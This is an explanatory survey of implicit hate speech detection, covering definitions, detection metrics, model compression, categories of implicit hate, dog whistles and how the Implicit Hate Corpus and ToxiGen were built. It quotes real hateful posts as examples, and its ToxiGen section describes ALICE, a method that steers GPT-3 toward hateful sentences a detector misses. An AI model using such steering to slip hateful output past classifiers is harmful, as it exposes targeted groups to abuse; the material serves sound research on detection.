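# Implicit hate speech and harmful output in language models: detection, mitigation and the effects of compression

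## Basic terms in hate speech detection and model compression

Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. Explicit hate speech does this directly, often with slurs or threats. Implicit hate speech uses coded or indirect language, such as irony, stereotypes or insinuation, and both people and software miss it more often. Social media platforms run automatic detectors on users' posts, and AI developers run similar tools on their own language models' output. Many people use compressed language models because the full-size versions need more memory than their machines have.

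### Hate speech, toxicity and offensive language

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition of hate speech as any communication that attacks people, or describes them in pejorative or discriminatory terms, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. The definition excludes criticism of states, public officials, religious leaders and articles of faith. It is not a legal definition, and international human rights law has no universal one. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) notes that the First Amendment protects hate speech in the United States, while Britain, Canada and France have laws against it.

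Researchers have produced many definitions of their own. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions from papers, platform policies, official documents and two chatbots, and broke them into parts. Almost all include a form of communication, a target, some problematic content, and an attribute of the target that motivates the attack. The attribute separates hate speech from merely offensive language. All hate speech is offensive on this account, but an obscene remark about someone's driving is not hate speech. Only some of the definitions mention that hate can be implicit.

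Dataset builders usually specify the attribute as a list of protected characteristics, and these lists differ. One labelling rule in *To Jev or Not?* (2026), an evaluation of moderation models, covers pregnancy and marriage or civil partnership, which the United Nations page does not name. Melis and colleagues advise against basing a definition on such a list because it changes with law and culture. Many datasets still use one, so in practice their builders decide which groups count as protected.

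Toxicity is a wider and vaguer idea than hate speech. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Its Perspective API, a free service that has scored text for toxicity since 2017, became the field's standard tool, but it will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service. Some of those papers use the toxicity score to study hate speech without mentioning that the two differ. The score also matches Jigsaw's definition only loosely, because annotators could label a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to make people leave, while the definition requires both.

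Other datasets mix the concepts by design. The guidelines of the MuTox dataset, which *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) reproduces, count profanity, hate speech, pornographic language and bullying as toxicity. A high toxicity score may therefore reflect only swearing, while a politely worded slander against a whole people can score low.

Davidson and colleagues sampled tweets containing words that internet users had reported as hateful, and had at least three people label each one. Of the 24,802 tweets that received a majority label, only 5% were labelled hate speech, while 76% were labelled offensive but not hateful. People quote rap lyrics that contain these words, and some use a slur among friends who belong to the group it names. A study that counted every tweet containing these words as hate speech would have overstated the problem many times over.

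Datasets also draw the boundaries between categories differently. Of the datasets whose definitions *SMARTER* (2025) compares, one labels posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and another as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. A crude insult that targets no group is "offensive" in the first and "not hate" in the second, so scores from the two are not directly comparable.

### An explicit post and an implicit one

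In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected tweets from American hate groups and their followers, and asked annotators whether each one attacked people over a protected characteristic, explicitly or implicitly. The instructions to annotators illustrate explicit hate with a threat to tear another user's limbs apart and feed them to sharks. The tweet ends with "you n-----", so a list of banned words is enough to catch it.

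ElSherief and colleagues classify the following post as implicit hate: "black people only seem to thrive in white countries. how strange". It contains no slur, curse or threat, and each word is harmless on its own. The reader has to infer the insult, which one annotator wrote out as "black people can't survive without white people". The post is an example of irony, one of their six categories of implicit hate.

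The instructions also include a tweet that could mislead in the opposite direction, because it is offensive but not hate speech. It calls its readers an obscene name while telling them that black people are brothers and that "we are all one race".

### From a text to a decision

A detector is a classifier that labels text as hateful (or toxic) or not. It first converts the text into numbers. The 2017 detector by Davidson and colleagues used weighted counts of words and short word sequences, along with measures of sentiment and readability. Newer detectors use neural networks, which learn how to represent a sentence as numbers. The detector then combines these numbers into a score, usually from 0 to 1, using settings learned from labelled examples. It flags the text if the score is at or above a threshold.

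According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's scores do not correspond to any real-world quantity, such as severity, prevalence or the share of annotators who would agree. A score of 0.8 therefore cannot safely be read as "80% likely to be hateful" or "very hateful". Jigsaw scaled the scores against a sample that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. Researchers also choose the threshold themselves, and many studies do not report how.

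Suppose a detector scores 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful:

| Detector's score | Hateful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 60 | 20 |
| From 0.3 up to 0.5 | 20 | 100 |
| Below 0.3 | 20 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 80 posts. Twenty of them are harmless, and these are its false positives. The 40 hateful posts that it passes are its false negatives. Four measures describe how well it did:

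- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: 60 of 80, or 0.75.
- **Recall** is the share of hateful posts that the detector finds: 60 of 100, or 0.60.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on one side only.
- **AUC** is the chance that a random hateful post scores above a random harmless one. The table allows 90,000 such pairs. The hateful post is in a higher band in 68,400 of them, and both posts share a band in 18,800, which count half. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, where 0.5 would be guessing.

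Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. At 0.3, the detector finds 80 of the hateful posts, so recall rises to 0.80, but it also flags 120 harmless ones. Precision drops to 0.40 and F1 to 0.53. The AUC does not change, because it depends only on how the detector ranks posts. This makes it useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to what users will experience. Despite its AUC of 0.86, this detector misses two in five hateful posts at a threshold of 0.5.

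Accuracy is even less reliable when hate is rare. The detector in the table classifies about 94% of posts correctly at a threshold of 0.5, but one that never flagged anything would still be correct on about 90%. An overall F1 can also hide poor performance on a rare class. The classifier by Davidson and colleagues reached an overall F1 of 0.90, mostly because of the many offensive tweets. For hate speech alone, its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. Some papers therefore report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

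### Language models, perplexity and refusal

Language models can both detect hateful text and write it. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities. Once "all" has been added, the probability of "the" is 0.77 and that of "our" is 0.04. The model repeats this step to produce longer texts, such as whole essays.

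Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by a text. For a text of N tokens, it is the probability that the model gives the whole text, raised to the power −1/N:

perplexity = P(text)^(−1/N)

The exponent corrects for length, since a longer text is always less probable. In the textbook's example, the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and a perplexity of about 1.7. The continuation "all our" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.04, or about 0.018, and a perplexity of about 7.5. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better when the text is good English that the model has not seen before. However, low perplexity does not show that a text is harmless, because a stereotype that is common on the web can be very easy to predict.

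A pretrained language model only continues text. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about gravity. To make a chat model, developers therefore train the pretrained model further on instructions paired with good responses, some of which are refusals. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which a user asks for help finding out someone's social security number, and the response apologises and declines. In a later stage, developers supply two answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust the model to make the preferred answer more probable. For harmful requests, the preferred answer is usually a refusal.

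Refusal is a behavior learned in training, which makes the model more likely to apologize than to give a helpful answer when it receives a harmful request. This behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and general knowledge, so changing those weights to save memory may also change the model's refusals.

### Why people compress models, and how

A model's weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes from the weights for each input, so they change with every new text. The "7B" in a model's name means it has about 7 billion weights.

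At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 GB of memory to store them. At 4.5 bits per weight, it needs about 3.9 GB (7 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 bytes). A 4-bit weight takes up 4.5 bits in total if every 32 weights share one 16-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per weight. A laptop with 8 GB of memory can hold the smaller version but not the larger. Both versions also need some memory for activations.

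Reasons to run a model locally include cost and rules against sending data to outside companies. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) expect both to lead many people to use compressed models. There are three main ways to compress a model.

**Pruning** sets some of a model's weights to zero or removes them, on the assumption that many contribute little. The pruned unit can range from a single weight to an entire layer.

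**Quantization** stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits by rounding each number to a nearby value on a coarser scale. Going from 16 bits to 8 counts as 50% compression, and going from 16 to 4 counts as 75%.

**Distillation** trains a small model to imitate a larger one. It produces a new network with its own weights, whereas pruning and quantization modify a copy of the original model.

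Many pruning and quantization methods also need calibration data, a small set of text samples that helps determine which weights to keep or how to round them. Most of the methods that Xu and colleagues tested used 128 samples. One model can therefore have many compressed versions, which differ in method, bit width and calibration data.

Engineers have mostly judged compressed models by whether perplexity stays low. Xu and colleagues consider that insufficient, because removing a fifth of a model may barely change its perplexity yet still damage its performance on practical tasks. Perplexity is even less informative about hate speech, and safety tests on compressed models have mostly measured overt toxicity, stereotyped answers or refusal of harmful requests, with much less attention to implicit hate. It is therefore still unclear whether people or software can reliably recognise implicit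 hate speech, and whether a model that developers have made less prone to produce it stays that way after pruning or quantization.

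## Why implicit hate is harder to recognise than explicit abuse

A word list can catch a slur, but the reader of an implicit post has to infer the insult. The hate-group tweets that ElSherief and colleagues collected include this example: "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". To see it as an attack, a reader has to take several steps:

1. Judge the tone. A company hiring local people horrifies nobody, so "Horrors" must be sarcastic.
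2. Spot what the tweet presupposes. Disney can only "be forced into" hiring Americans if it does not hire them now.
3. Work out who is meant. The tweet names no minority, but it suggests that Disney hires foreigners instead.
4. Add background knowledge. The tweet comes from the circle of a hate group, so "Americans" probably means white Americans, and the real target is non-white workers.
5. Draw the conclusion, which is that these workers hold jobs they have no right to.

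A detector that matches words against a list cannot take any of these steps. None of the words in the tweet is offensive, and adding "Disney" or "Americans" to the list would flag ordinary business news. A list of minority groups would not help either, because the tweet mentions none.

### Six categories of implicit hate

The six categories that ElSherief and colleagues use can overlap, and together they covered 98.6% of the implicit hate in the sample. The researchers then trained detectors on the corpus. The best was a version of BERT, a neural language model from 2018, and they counted how many test posts in each category it classified as harmless.

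| Category | What such posts do | Example | Passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement | Celebrate the in-group's power, or praise hate groups and their ideas | "Hitler was Germany – Germans shall rise again!" | 36.3% |
| Grievance | Present the majority as the real victim of racism | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" | 29.6% |
| Stereotype | Link a group with crime or terrorism, or spread misinformation such as Holocaust denial | A plea for "the black people in Chicago to stop killing one another" | 23.3% |
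| Inferiority | Imply that one group is worth less than another | "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" | 12.3% |
| Irony | Demean a group through sarcasm, humour or satire | The Disney tweet | 9.3% |
| Threat | Suggest that a group should lose rights, opportunities or safety | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" | 5.5% |

Incitement and grievance make up 44% of the implicit tweets in the corpus. If the test tweets had the same mix, these two categories produced about two-thirds of the misses.

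The wording of the posts may explain part of the ranking. The threat in the table names its target and demands action against it. Incitement often praises the speaker's own group without mentioning the target, as in another tweet from the corpus, "white revolution is the only solution". Grievance posts complain about unfairness, as many harmless political posts do.

However, the way the researchers built the corpus probably matters as much. Their first round of labelling found only 57 threats, 134 ironic tweets and 241 about inferiority. To find more, they trained a classifier on the tweets they already had and had annotators label the similar ones it picked out. They also imported posts from two other datasets, and the number of threats rose to 666. A classifier tends to pick posts that resemble the ones it already recognises, and ElSherief and colleagues acknowledge that such posts may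 be easier to classify. The three categories enlarged in this way also have the lowest miss rates. The 5.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a detector would miss veiled threats on a real platform, and the low figure for irony is doubtful for the same reason. The incitement and grievance categories hardly grew, so their higher miss rates are more believable.

### What the missed posts have in common

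ElSherief and colleagues also read 100 randomly chosen false negatives from the same detector and noted what made each one difficult. The shares of posts with each difficulty add up to 109%, so some posts had more than one.

The most common, at 25%, was entity framing, the way a post presents the people in it. A headline that begins "three Muslims convicted" may be accurate, but it works as propaganda when the account posting it reports only crimes by Muslims. Framing can also be positive, as when a post describes a Nazi soldier as "super cool". Another 19% depended on discourse relations, the unstated links between parts of a text. "I like him and he's white" combines two harmless statements, but it is racist because it suggests that the speaker likes him because he is white.

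Idioms and colloquial speech appeared in 17% of the misses ("infrastructure is the white man's game") and irony in 15% ("hey kids, wanna replace white people"). Understanding a further 11% required common sense about social life. To recognise "POC need us and not the other way around" as an insult to people of colour, the reader must know that people look down on dependants. Metaphor accounted for 7%, including a post about a "mongrel future", which compares people of mixed ancestry to dogs.

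The remaining difficulty, in 15% of the posts, was coded symbols, such as the hashtag #WPWW ("white pride world wide") and the triple parentheses that antisemites put around a word to mark someone as Jewish. This is the only one of the difficulties that a longer list of banned terms could fix, and only until users invent new symbols.

Giving the detector background facts did not improve its scores. The researchers matched words in the tweets to entries in Wikidata and ConceptNet, two public knowledge bases, and fed that information to the model. They suggest that the task needs more reasoning about how the people and things in a post relate to each other.

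Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Sheep’s Skin, Wolf’s Deeds* that even models built for content moderation often classify metaphorical hate as harmless. One possible reason comes from *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), which tested language models on question answering and other tasks. Their performance depended more on sentence length and on how many words two texts shared than on whether the text contained a metaphor.

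### Harmless text about minorities

Detectors also flag harmless posts that mention minorities. Hateful posts mention minorities often, so a detector trained on them can learn that the name of a group predicts hate. Researchers call this identity-term bias. *TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites a dataset in which over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic. A detector that flagged every one of those mentions would be right more than nine times in ten without learning anything about what the posts claim.

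This shortcut causes both false positives and false negatives. Hartvigsen and colleagues list sentences that fooled at least one of five well-known classifiers. A classifier flagged "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong" as hateful, although it is a harmless sentence containing words that often appear near hate speech. Another sentence, which claims that "they" have "been bred to be good at sports and entertainment", was not flagged. It is hateful but uses a pronoun in place of the group's name.

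The BERT detector of ElSherief and colleagues had the same bias, even though most of its training tweets contained no slurs. It flagged too many tweets containing words such as "Jew" and "Black", and it tended to treat any discussion of diversity as white grievance. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) found that larger language models can also flag too much text.

These false positives often do the most harm to the people the detector is supposed to protect, because those people mention their own group more than others do. Hartvigsen and colleagues also warn that a biased filter on a language model's output may block most text about minorities, hateful or not.

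### Dog whistles

A dog whistle is an expression with one meaning for the general public and another, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) quotes a post on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, that calls for a ban on "dual citizens" in government. Most readers would see a view about citizenship law, but others would recognise the old accusation that Jews are disloyal to the countries they live in.

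The double meaning lets the speaker deny the hateful one. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, cite the legal scholar Ian Haney-López's account of Ronald Reagan, who told stories about "welfare queens" and "strapping young bucks" on food stamps, then denied any racism and stressed that he had never mentioned race. The double meaning also helps speakers avoid automatic moderation, which Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, describe as one of the purposes of dog whistles. Coded terms also give the people who use them a sense of belonging, according to *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (2024).

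People outside the group find dog whistles difficult too. Kruk and colleagues showed 62 crowd workers sentences from a set of 100, half of which contained a dog whistle. The workers correctly judged whether a sentence contained one 67% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They chose the correct definition from a list 47% of the time. All four language models tested were more accurate on both tasks. The best, a version of Google's Gemini, reached 87% and 74% after seeing a few worked examples.

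Models define a group's slang much more accurately when they can see how the group uses it. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.3 on slang from two extremist forums, with experts judging its definitions. For Incels, a misogynist forum, 45% of the definitions were correct when the model had only the word and a general definition of in-group language. With fuller instructions and ten example posts, 90% were correct. For Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, only 74% were correct with ten posts. The researchers think this is because Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols. A reader can guess from a few posts that "gymcel" has something to do with exercise, but is unlikely to work out that KLASP stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle".

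Examples can also mislead a model. "Apache" refers to a transphobic meme on one of these forums, but all ten posts the model was given for this word were about real helicopters. De Kock and colleagues also note that developers often remove toxic text from training data so that models will not write it, which may leave the models less able to understand it.

All of these tests start from terms that researchers already know. Sasse and colleagues tested whether software can discover new ones. They gave three existing methods a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and measured how well the methods found the rest. The F-scores, weighted towards precision, were around 5% or lower. Their own method, which uses a language model to examine similar posts, scored 2 to 20 points higher.

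### Words that change meaning

Lists of coded terms go out of date because ordinary words keep acquiring hateful meanings. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, started with more than 20,000 entries from existing lists of abusive words and narrowed them to 19 that have both a literal and a derogatory sense. "Snowflake" is now a political insult and "ratchet" a misogynistic one, but people still use the words literally for weather and tools. Depending on whether a fixed list includes "snowflake", it will either flag weather reports or miss the insult. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) likewise attributes both false negatives and false positives to ageing word lists.

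It is less clear how much this change harms modern detectors. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and found that most were worse at detecting hate in later posts. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, F1 on the hateful class fell from 0.76 to 0.60. They suggest that models rely on older associations, such as reading "gammon" as ham and missing the word's newer use as a political insult in Britain.

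However, the share of hateful posts in the sample also seems to have fallen, from about half in 2017 to about 30% in 2022. This estimate is based on the harmless-post scores of a small model that never correctly flagged a hateful post. A class's F1 score falls as the class becomes rarer, even if the detector is just as good. GPT-4o's scores imply that it found about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from roughly 31% to 36%. Most of its apparent decline therefore comes from the change in the sample.

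The second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues is more convincing because it compares sentences in pairs. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined word that kept the meaning the same. The labels should not have changed, but six of the 20 models labelled the two versions differently in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9% of pairs and Perspective in 3%.

### Posts that need the thread or the speaker

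Some posts can't be judged from their wording alone. A union member angry about outsourcing, for example, could have written the Disney tweet. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) distinguishes conversational context, such as earlier replies, from background knowledge about the world. Most labelled datasets contain isolated posts, so detectors usually have neither. Missing context also affects the labels. Brook and Markov cite a 2021 study by Menini and colleagues in which annotators labelled 18% of posts as abusive without the surrounding conversation, but 10% when they could see it.

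Adding context does not always help. Brook and Markov had a language model write background notes for tweets from the corpus of ElSherief and colleagues and gave these to a detector. Overall performance improved slightly, but the detector missed 158 hateful posts that it had caught without the notes. One was "Yes kill all Christians", and the researchers think the long neutral explanation diluted the hate. The detector also wrongly flagged 187 harmless posts that it had passed before, including one that warned people against becoming a "groyper", a member of a far-right movement. The note for that post had linked the word to hateful ideologies.

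Since different posts lack different things, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, sort comments by what a detector needs in order to judge them:

- **Shallow** comments have an intent that is visible on the surface, such as "Black people should just go back to the cotton fields."
- **Targeted** comments hide the target behind a reference to a person, place or event. "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea" alludes to enslaved Africans thrown overboard from ships.
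- **Context-dependent** comments are ambiguous without the situation. "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that" could be praise or mockery.

Wang and colleagues found that the same lightweight classifier did best on shallow comments in all four of their datasets, two in English and two in Chinese. On one English set, it correctly classified about 82% of shallow comments, 67% of targeted ones and 66% of context-dependent ones. On the other English set, the gap was only about three points. They then used a separate method for each of the two harder types. On the first English set, explanations written by a language model raised accuracy on targeted comments to 84%, and a group of AI agents that guesses the missing situation raised accuracy on context-dependent comments to 81%.

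These gains support the idea that detecting each type requires different information, but the agents never see the real conversation. They infer a likely one, which can be wrong. The system did not flag "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities", which the dataset labels as hateful, because the cheerful wording led it to infer a harmless setting.

### Hard or just ambiguous?

One objection to these results is that some of the missed posts may not be hateful. If reasonable readers disagree about a post, a detector that disagrees with the official label has not clearly failed.

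Disagreement over the labels partly supports this objection. The three crowd workers who labelled each tweet for ElSherief and colleagues all agreed on only 46% of the tweets. Trained annotators later reviewed the 4,909 tweets that the workers had labelled as implicit hate, and about 15% were removed because the annotators judged them not hateful. Brook and Markov also found tweets in the finished corpus that seemed mislabelled or open to more than one valid reading. Some of the misses in the table of categories are therefore probably labelling errors.

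Implicit hate can also be hard to recognise because readers don't know the terms, even when the meaning isn't ambiguous. Two researchers with experience of dog whistles independently labelled the test sentences for Kruk and colleagues and discarded fewer than five because they disagreed, but crowd workers did poorly on the same sentences. The Incels slang was similar, since a model given ten example posts could define most of it correctly.

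More information can resolve the meaning of some ambiguous posts but not others. A glossary explains #WPWW, and the rest of the thread may clarify the comment about the "brave" outfit. A speaker who wants deniability will try to write posts that stay ambiguous whatever the reader knows. A yes-or-no label on such a post only records which reading the annotators found more likely.

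## How benchmarks of implicit hate speech are built

A benchmark is a labelled dataset on which researchers train and compare detectors. Choosing which texts to include and whose judgements to use as labels is harder for implicit hate than for slurs, because a keyword search does not find the texts and annotators often disagree about them. Few such datasets exist. *Focal Inferential Infusion Coupled with Tractable Density Discrimination for Implicit Hate Detection* (2023) reports that a search for "implicit" in a catalogue of hate speech datasets returned four results. The most widely used dataset is the Implicit Hate Corpus, the collection of tweets that ElSherief and colleagues published with *Latent Hatred*. ToxiGen, which Hartvigsen and colleagues released a year later, is about twelve times as large because a language model wrote its texts.

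### The Implicit Hate Corpus

ElSherief and colleagues started from a list of American hate groups kept by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation. For each of the eight largest ideologies on the list, including white nationalism, black separatism and anti-Muslim hate, they picked the three Twitter accounts with the most followers. The timelines of these accounts from 2015 to 2017, including retweets and replies, contained 4,748,226 tweets.

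This choice limits the corpus to one country, one platform and three years. It also favours organised groups with an audience over ordinary users who make occasional remarks. A random split into training and test tweets will usually put the same accounts on both sides, so a detector can score higher by learning their style.

The researchers next calculated how strongly each noun, adjective and hashtag was associated with one ideology, and kept the top 25 words for each ideology. They discarded tweets that contained none of these words, so the annotators never saw hateful tweets that used other vocabulary. Harmless tweets also had to contain at least one of the words, so a detector cannot succeed just by spotting "immigration" or "sharia". Some of the words have little to do with the ideology. The top neo-Nazi nouns include "bjp", "india" and "modi", which come from Indian party politics,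 and the Ku Klux Klan hashtags include #opkkk and #hoodsoff, which come from a campaign to unmask Klan members.

To remove explicit hate, the researchers ran HateSonar, the 2017 detector by Davidson and colleagues, and deleted every tweet it classified as offensive. They then deleted any tweet containing a word from either of two lists of profanity and slurs. As a result, only 3.2% of the hateful posts in the corpus contain a swear word, compared with 69.8% in the dataset by Davidson and colleagues. The filters also removed posts that combine insinuation with swearing. The corpus is not a fair test of word lists or HateSonar because it lacks most of the posts they can detect.

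Three crowd workers then labelled each of about 20,000 tweets as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. They had to pass a short test first, and they saw only the text of the tweet. All three agreed on 45.6% of the tweets, and at least two agreed on 95.3%. These figures imply that two randomly chosen workers gave the same label about 62% of the time. Random guesses made in proportion to the final labels would have matched about 55% of the time. The true chance level is probably somewhat lower, since a majority vote exaggerates the most common label, but the margin is still small. The vote labelled 4,909 tweets as implicit hate, 933 as explicit hate and about 13,300 as neither. Just over half of these labels came from a two-to-one vote.

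Crowd workers could not sort the implicit tweets into the six categories. In trials they agreed less than 30% of the time, so the researchers trained three research assistants as experts. They measured the experts' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each label 30% of posts hateful. They would agree by chance on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of posts. If they agree on 79%, kappa is (0.79 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.5.

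After seven practice batches, the experts reached a kappa of 0.61 on 150 tweets. Halfway through the work, they reached 0.55 on another 150. Agreement was higher on threats, at 1.00 and then 0.66, and lower on irony, at 0.40 and then 0.31. Outside these checks, each expert labelled a separate share of the tweets. Most "irony" labels are therefore one person's opinion, and another expert could easily have chosen differently.

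ElSherief and colleagues then enlarged the three rarest categories (threats, irony and inferiority). They used their classifier to pick 1,800 more tweets for each. To offset the classifier's bias toward easy examples, they also imported posts from two older datasets, Social Bias Frames and the Gab Hate Corpus, but those posts carry quirks of their original dataset that a detector can exploit. The experts rejected or reclassified most of the candidates, and each category grew by between 609 and 663 posts, bringing the implicit total to 6,346. For each implicit post, two annotators also wrote down the target and what the post implies about it.

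The full Implicit Hate Corpus has 22,584 posts, but many papers use a different version. Brook and Markov used 21,480 tweets, of which 33% were implicit hate and 5% explicit. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) used 18,666 and left out explicit hate. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) counted explicit hate as a negative, so flagging a slur counts as a false positive. Two papers that both cite results on the Implicit Hate Corpus can therefore report very different F1 scores for equally good detectors.

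### ToxiGen and ALICE

Hartvigsen and colleagues had GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, write sentences because they wanted more examples than anyone could collect by hand. They also wanted equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences about each group, so that a group's name alone would not predict the label.

For each of 13 groups, Hartvigsen and colleagues built one set of harmless example sentences, starting from blogs and news articles, and one set of toxic examples, starting from a hate forum and Reddit. They showed the examples to GPT-3, added its best output to the set and repeated the process. Each prompt listed five random examples from one set, with a hyphen before each sentence and an extra hyphen at the end, where GPT-3 added a new sentence in the same style. This produced 274,186 statements, roughly 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless for each group. The researchers call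 98.2% of the statements implicit, but this only means that they contain no word from a list of profanity.

About 5% of the statements come from a method called ALICE, which searches for sentences that fool a detector. A language model normally chooses each token by its own probabilities. ALICE also considers how a detector would rate the text with that token added:

log p(next token | text so far) ∝ λ_L log p_LM(next token | text so far) + λ_C log p_CLF(text so far with next token)

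Here p_LM is GPT-3's probability for the token. The detector is HateBERT, a version of BERT retrained on abusive language, and p_CLF is its probability that the text with that token added belongs to a chosen class. The chosen class is "harmless" after a toxic prompt, which steers the search toward hateful text that HateBERT misses. It is "toxic" after a harmless prompt, which steers the search toward innocent text that HateBERT flags. The weights λ_L and λ_C were both 0.5.

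Suppose GPT-3 is continuing a toxic prompt and has two candidate tokens:

| Token | GPT-3's probability | HateBERT's probability of "harmless" | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 × ln 0.40 + 0.5 × ln 0.20 = −1.26 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.5 × ln 0.20 + 0.5 × ln 0.70 = −0.98 |

GPT-3 alone would rank A first because it assigns A twice the probability of B, but ALICE ranks B first because B has the higher combined score. In practice, ALICE keeps the ten best partial sentences at every step and extends each one, up to 30 tokens.

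### Labels that come from the prompt

Nobody checked most of these statements. Each one takes its label from its prompt, so GPT-3's continuation is labeled toxic if the five examples in the prompt were toxic.

Hartvigsen and colleagues had three crowd workers examine each of 792 statements. The workers rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as toxic. For 90.5% of the statements, a majority of workers thought a human was the author. They judged 30.2% harmful and 4% ambiguous, and classified almost 95% of the toxic ones as hate speech. These results show that GPT-3 could write convincing implicit hate, but they don't show how often the prompt's label is right.

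Two other checks address that question. In one, the researchers generated an ordinary statement and an ALICE statement from each of 125 prompts. In the other, workers rated 8,960 random statements from the training data. The table shows the share of statements for which the workers' verdict matched the prompt's label.

| Prompt | Check | Ordinary output | ALICE output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 62 prompts | 67.7% | 40.3% |
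| Toxic | Random training statements | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| Harmless | 63 prompts | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Harmless | Random training statements | 90.0% | 93.2% |

The result for ALICE in the 62-prompt check is plausible, because steering a sentence towards what a detector classifies as harmless can make it actually harmless. But with only 62 prompts, the percentages represent 42 and 25 statements, and each has a margin of error of about 12 points. In the larger check, ALICE's toxic labels were right more often than the ordinary method's. The two methods did not use the same prompts there, so the larger check is weaker for comparing them, but it gives a better estimate of how many labels in the dataset are wrong.

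Ordinary output makes up 95% of ToxiGen. If the larger sample is typical, about 42% of the statements labelled toxic and 10% of those labelled harmless are mislabelled, or roughly a quarter of the dataset overall. The workers also made mistakes. For example, they rated a statement thanking "MGTOW" as harmless, probably because they did not recognise the name of a misogynist movement.

Later researchers have dealt with the errors in several ways. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch, used only statements where a classifier's score strongly supported the prompt's label. This removes many errors but probably also many of the subtlest sentences, since classifier scores are strongest for easy ones. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* used the human ratings, by which 38%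 of the training statements are hateful instead of half. Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, kept only the 6,541 human-rated statements for which all annotators named the same target group. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, found ToxiGen's labels "particularly noisy" and included some of its statements in a new hand-labelled set.

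Even with these errors, training on ToxiGen makes detectors better at ranking posts that people wrote. HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.67 on the Implicit Hate Corpus, from 0.60 to 0.71 on Social Bias Frames, and from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.66 on DynaHate, a dataset of posts that people wrote to fool a detector. A RoBERTa-based detector improved from 0.57 to 0.66 on the Implicit Hate Corpus but only from 0.49 to 0.54 on DynaHate.

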